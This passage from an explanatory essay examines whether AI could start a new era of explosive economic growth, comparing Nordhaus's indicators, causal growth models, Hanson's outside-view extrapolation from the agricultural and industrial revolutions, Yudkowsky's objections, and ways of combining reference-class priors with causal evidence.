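- If ideas are easy enough to find, growth explodes even though people still do all the production.
- If faster innovation means that new products quickly replace each other, inventors earn less from each one, and growth may not rise at all.

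The survey also connects AI with the farming era, because its equations for full automation become Kremer's population model if people take the place of machines. This links past and future more strongly than a fitted curve does, because the conditions that must hold in both cases are explicit and economists can try to measure each one separately.

### Nordhaus's signs

Mechanism-based models also predict signs that would appear before growth takes off. Nordhaus derived six such predictions from his model and checked them against American data up to about 2013.

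| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it was no faster after 1990 than before |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital goods become cheaper relative to wages at an increasing pace | No: the yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | No: it grew slightly more slowly |
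| Information technology and intellectual property become a larger part of capital | Yes: software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 |
| Wages rise faster | No: growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Even the two positive signs were changing slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021 and again concluded that such a takeoff was not near. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 does not change the result.

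Stanford Digital Economy Lab's newer *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 signs of a transformation, including three of Nordhaus's. The others include interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, it rated two signs as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. It rated four as mild and six as neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

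That score probably makes the case for a takeoff look stronger than it is. The lab compares recent data with a range of outcomes simulated from figures up to 2019, and labels the top fifth mild or strong evidence. Even without a transformation, two or three of 12 signs would be expected to land there by chance. The comparison also assumes trends stopped in 2010, so a sign can score well just by continuing an old trend, as both of the strong signs do.

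Two of the lab's other signs come close to measuring labour's share in the AI supply chain, which *Explosive growth from substitution* said nobody had seriously estimated. They track the share of spending on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital, after counting wages paid by suppliers. If machines were beginning to build more machines with little human help, capital's share should rise towards 100%. In electronics, it has stayed flat or fallen slightly. This is better evidence against an early takeoff than slow economic growth, because electronics is an industry where a takeoff should begin.

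In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. They attribute the recent improvement in productivity mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI became widespread.

These signs would give the most warning of a gradual takeoff. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI automated research before production, economic data might barely change until shortly before growth exploded. They also show that full automation could begin without a sudden advance in AI. If machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. The absence of these signs today is therefore good evidence that a takeoff has not begun, but weaker evidence that it is decades away.

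Economists disagree about which way some indicators should move. Nordhaus expected capital to grow much faster than output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this indicator out because capital might grow faster than output at first but more slowly later, once a shortage of labour no longer limited how much machines could produce.

### Models that agree about the past

Models of causes also have a serious weakness, because several can explain the same history but suggest, by analogy, different requirements for AI to accelerate growth. Hansen and Prescott's model produces an industrial revolution through a switch to factories, so AI would need to replace scarce labour. Galor and Weil's produces one through population and schooling, so AI would need to improve and multiply researchers. Growiec's produces one through new hardware, so AI would need to direct enough capable machines.

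The same problem affects models of research. The number of American researchers has grown enormously, yet technology has improved at a fairly steady rate. Ideas may have become harder to find, or additional researchers may add little because many experiments have to happen one after another. The table shows what would follow if AI caused a one-time tenfold increase in research effort when technology was growing 2% a year. As before, λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress.

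| Explanation of steady growth | Technology growth at first | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, λ = 1 | 20% | 2.2 times as high |
| Ideas get harder to find, λ = 0.25 | 3.6% | 2.2 times as high |
| More researchers no longer speed up progress | 2% | Unchanged |

The first two rows match Bloom's estimate of about one-third for the ratio of λ to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek explain that this evidence cannot show whether λ and that rate are both high or both very low. Historical data can therefore support an estimate of the ratio but leave the speed of an AI takeoff almost completely uncertain.

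Forecasts also vary because economists use different assumptions about AI in the same equations, as Korinek and colleagues do in their three scenarios for 2030. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI's abilities but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

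New evidence could narrow some of these differences. AI developers could give similar research problems to ten machine researchers and to 1,000, allow each group the same computing power for experiments, and compare how quickly they make progress. This would provide an estimate of λ for machines, which data on human researchers can't provide. The estimate would be much less informative about research in medicine or engineering, where patient trials and full-scale tests take time however many researchers are available.

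## Whether two or three past transitions can support a forecast

Causal models that give similar accounts of the past can still give different predictions about AI, so some forecasters look only at how earlier transitions turned out, rather than at their causes. Psychologists call this an outside view. The forecaster puts AI in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and expects a similar result. An inside view works from the details of the new case. The outside view works well in everyday planning, but growth-mode changes are rare and differ greatly from one another, and a change started by AI might have different causes.

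### Two cases or three

Hanson measured each acceleration by how many times the doubling time halved. In his preferred fit, it halved 7.9 times with farming and 7.2 times with industry. He also included an earlier jump of 7.3 halvings, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. He applied each of these three jumps to a doubling time of 6.3 years to get his forecast of a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "remarkably precise".

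The forecast is too precise even if, as he assumes, every jump is a random draw from one unchanging distribution. If the draws are also independent, a fourth has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the first three.

A 95% prediction range should contain the next draw 95% of the time. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the range is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

- n is the number of past cases.
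- s is their standard deviation, which measures how far apart they are.
- t allows for the small sample. It is 12.7 for two cases and 4.3 for three.

For farming and industry alone, the average is 7.55 halvings and s is 0.495, so the range is 7.55 ± 7.7. At the bottom of that range, growth does not speed up at all. At the top, it becomes almost 40,000 times as fast, and an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in just over three hours.

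The table repeats the calculation with the brain-growth era and with Hanson's simpler fit. That fit splits the industrial transition into two steps, which the table counts as one jump of 5.8 halvings.

| Cases | Halvings | 95% range for the next speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, preferred fit | 7.9, 7.2 | None to almost 40,000 times |
| The same, with brain growth | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | About 50 to 650 times |
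| Farming and industry, simpler fit | 8.1, 5.8 | A huge slowdown to several billion times |
| The same, with brain growth | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | About 2.5 to 7,000 times |

Adding a third transition makes the forecast look useful, but that transition is the most doubtful of the three. Hanson estimated it from fossils, which suggest that the largest animal's mass doubled about every 70 million years and relative brain size about every 50 million. Neither measures economic output. In IEEE Spectrum, he called attempts to identify such early transitions "very speculative" and mentioned the growth of the universe as a possible still earlier era.

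The calculation also treats the past figures as exact. Industry's doubling time could be 6.3 or 15 years, depending on the estimate. Switching between them changes the size of industry's jump by 1.25 halvings, which is more than the difference between the farming and industry jumps in the preferred fit. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a new growth mode will arrive. It gives a range for the size of the next jump but no probability that one will happen.

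Hanson used the same approach to estimate when a new mode might begin, by counting how many times output doubled within each era. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed by the time he wrote. Only the brain-growth era gave a later date, 2072. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

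### How alike the cases are

The transitions to farming and industry had little in common apart from faster growth. Farming began in many places and mainly increased the population, while industry began in one country and eventually made people much richer. The switch to industry was also far more gradual than the switch to farming, relative to the pace of growth that followed each. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson adds that the gains from each successive transition went to a larger share of the population.

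Such variety could strengthen the forecast. If very different causes produced jumps of similar size, the size may not depend much on the cause, and a jump caused by AI might be about as large. But the jumps are similar only in Hanson's preferred fit. In the simpler fit, farming sped up growth about 270-fold and industry 57-fold.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions may not be separate cases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, plots world output against years before 2050, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The data then lie close to a straight line, and the two revolutions appear as small deviations from it. If one continuous process produced both, forecasters have no sample of separate jumps from which to predict the next one.

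### Innovations that left growth unchanged

Farming and industry are on Hanson's list because growth jumped after them. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for estimating the size of a jump, but it cannot show how often a major innovation causes one, just as surveying only lottery winners cannot show the chance that a ticket wins.

In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky about AI, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson acknowledged that groups of tools sometimes improve one another very quickly, but that these bursts usually soon run out. At most three in human history changed the world's growth rate for long. *Foom Debate, Again* similarly compares three lasting accelerations with "many dozens" of factors that became more or less important. If "many dozens" means 36, there was one lasting acceleration for every 12 factors.

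The share of technological transformations that started a new growth mode depends on which list is used. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists five, each linked to one or more general-purpose technologies. The first two together correspond to the first industrial revolution, and none of the other three clearly started a new growth mode. If the first two count as one, the share is one in four.

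Both lists probably leave out promising starts that failed. The historian Ian Morris describes one in an interview, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. More than 30,000 years ago at Sungir, near Moscow, hunter-gatherers buried their dead, including children, in clothes covered with thousands of handmade beads. If the graves were from a later period, archaeologists would assume they belonged to a ruling family. Many think that unusually rich local food supplies allowed a few people to gain power, though others disagree. Similar societies appeared elsewhere and then vanished. Estimates of world output would not show whether any of them had begun to grow faster.

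The wider record can also support the opposite forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that general-purpose technologies have always been crude and expensive at first, and that suppliers, businesses and users need time to adapt. Its main argument against a fast takeoff is that none has happened before. But early steam engines were also crude and expensive, and they still helped bring about a new growth mode. The precedent is therefore better evidence about how fast a transition will be than about whether one will happen. AI's rapid progress at research tasks also makes it an unusual case.

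### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky accepts that outside views work in some cases. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had usually finished similar work one day before the deadline. Their record was a better guide than their plans because the same students were doing the same kind of task. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many like it.

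Past growth-mode changes do not meet that standard. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), argues that an outside view should work less well when the new case differs more from the past cases than those cases differ from each other. He thinks self-improving AI is such a case because it would change the minds that produce new technology, while those minds stayed much the same through the agricultural and industrial transitions.

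He compares the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so the US central bank tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the old relationship depended on how employers and workers behaved, and it broke down when the new policy led them to expect the inflation and act differently.

When the causes change, Yudkowsky recommends what he calls a weak inside view, in which a forecaster works out what the change would do but predicts only the direction of its effect. For example, if engineers could think a million times as fast, technology should improve faster, though nobody could say exactly how much faster.

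He also complains that each forecaster finds a different reference class obvious, and calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis".

| Who proposed it | Past cases | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Humans, farming and industry | The economy starts doubling in weeks or months |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | A break far larger than past growth suggests |
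| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Steady improvement in computer chips | The existing trend continues |
| A LessWrong writer | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing happens, as none of them came true |

Yudkowsky's own reference class contains only two cases, and he chose it to make a point. The first is the start of life. Before then, a star that burned longer did not pass its qualities on to other stars, but living things could copy themselves, so useful changes accumulated. The second is human design, which produced new things far faster than evolution could. He would group self-improving AI with these two changes, but he would prefer not to argue by analogy at all.

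The class of failed prophecies is the weakest of the four. It contains only predictions, and Roodman notes that hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so the class omits two events that did transform the world. Its record is a good reason to distrust people who announce a new age, but it is little evidence of how often new ages begin.

### Hanson's answers

Hanson replied that two things can be similar for one purpose and different for another. A hammer's length and conductivity matter when judging whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, while its size and weight matter when judging whether it is easy to carry. AI and farming could likewise be very different technologies and still be alike in the ways that affect growth. Hanson takes his categories from the economics of growth, and he argues that thousands of researchers have tested them on many real cases,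 whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation are largely his own.

Yudkowsky answered that using the single word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the argument in advance. He has a point, because economists have tested their categories mostly on growth within the industrial era. They have had only two or three chances to test them on changes between growth modes, and Hanson is forecasting such a change.

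Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end the discussion. Hanson had written in a 2008 post that people who took an inside view would make excuses for why the next transition was an exception. In comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson called the accusation unfair, saying he had made many other arguments and kept discussing the subject. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to end debate, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post.

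Their disagreement predates the 2008 debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) argued that inside views are so often wrong that even a crude outside view usually improves on them. He suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky questioned the choice of that class over, say, predictions by people whose names end in N. He warned that people who already have an answer in mind will tend to choose a class that supports it.

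Hanson himself saw a chance of one quarter to one half that the series of accelerations would not continue roughly as before. *Foom Debate, Again* describes past transitions as a "useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate to revise with other evidence, and denies that any hidden law makes them alike. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Yudkowsky has the better argument about the size of the next jump. He objected that nobody could know enough to predict a doubling time of between a month and a year, and the range for farming and industry alone is much wider than that. But Hanson is right that untested causal theories are also easy to get wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Part of their disagreement comes from the term "outside view". *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use it in several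 senses and that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed dropping it.

### When a weak analogy is useful

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to judge analogies. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) summarises her distinction between a positive analogy, the properties two things share, and a negative analogy, the properties in which they differ. She also separated the similarities between the two things from the relations among properties within each. An analogy can be informative despite many differences if the shared property produced the result.

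Plato's argument for life after death lacks this kind of link. As Yudkowsky retells it in *The Outside View's Domain*, waking follows its opposite, sleep, and life is the opposite of death, so the living must come from the dead. The argument doesn't include what causes a sleeper to wake.

By Hesse's test, the industrial acceleration is a useful precedent for AI in one respect. Growth sped up in England partly because producers became less dependent on scarce land, and AI could make producers today less dependent on scarce labour. AI does not have to resemble a steam engine in other ways for the comparison to hold. The comparison supports a prediction that growth would rise if machines replaced labour, but it is little help in estimating by how much.

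A single case can also disprove a claim that something is impossible. The Industrial Revolution, for example, disproves the claim that a large economy's growth cannot speed up. People who study the control of dangerous technologies also have few cases to draw on, because nuclear weapons are often the only close precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports worries about relying on one case and on a biased historical record, but finds that such comparisons are useful for more than supplying policies to copy.

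### Combining past cases with causal evidence

A forecaster does not have to choose between past cases and arguments about causes. One way to combine them is to take a starting probability from the past cases and then adjust it for evidence about AI:

new odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if AI were going to start a new growth mode than if it were not. Suppose one in 12 major innovations starts a new mode, so the starting odds are 1 to 11. If the evidence is ten times more likely if AI will start one, the odds become 10 to 11, or a 48% chance.

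The table uses the two rates from the lists of innovations and a 1% chance for someone who trusts the record of failed prophecies. A record with no successes doesn't justify a chance of zero, because the next case could still be the first success. The strengths of evidence are only examples.

| Starting chance | Evidence 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
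| 1 in 100 | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 in 12 | 21% | 48% | 73% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 77% | 91% |

The choice of reference class still matters a great deal, but strong evidence can outweigh a low starting probability. *In defense of the outside view* gives the example of American presidents. Someone who knows only that a person is American should put the chance that they are president at about one in 300 million. The chance is far higher for a leading candidate, and the starting figure no longer matters for someone already in office. In the paper's view, AI would count as an exception to the record of failed predictions if someone showed how it differs, but not merely because its supporters say it does.

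A forecaster who groups AI with farming and industry because it might replace human labour has already used that possibility to raise the starting probability of a growth acceleration. That possibility should not be counted twice, so further adjustments need new evidence, such as machines actually taking over most jobs or capital's share of income rising quickly.

People disagree about how strong the causal evidence is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Davidson and a co-author reply in *Rebooting the Singularity* that both a weak and a strong form of the idea still deserve serious attention, which could be true even if the idea is improbable. The dispute is about AI's abilities rather than economic output.

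Morris gives more weight to the historical pattern. He thinks the long acceleration of growth will continue, and expects change as abrupt as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But he also says that machine intelligence can only be compared to biological intelligence, and that even this comparison is very imperfect. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that even a much smaller jump in growth would be enormous. If growth rose from 3.5% to 10.5% a year, the economy would be about 22,000 times as large after a century, rather than about 30 times.

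The two kinds of evidence can also be useful when they conflict. Slower population growth and steady growth in American incomes suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, while Roodman's fitted curve points to an explosion. Roodman asks why they differ rather than averaging them, and concludes that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than it explains two centuries of steady growth. He therefore thinks the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests, and could collapse as well as accelerate.

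Past transitions add little to a causal model's estimate of how much growth would accelerate. Davidson's forecast uses a threshold of 30% growth a year, about ten times today's rate. That increase is well within the range based on farming and industry alone, but so are no acceleration and an acceleration thousands of times larger. When the brain-growth era is included, Hanson's preferred fit suggests that 30% is too slow, while his simpler fit still allows it.
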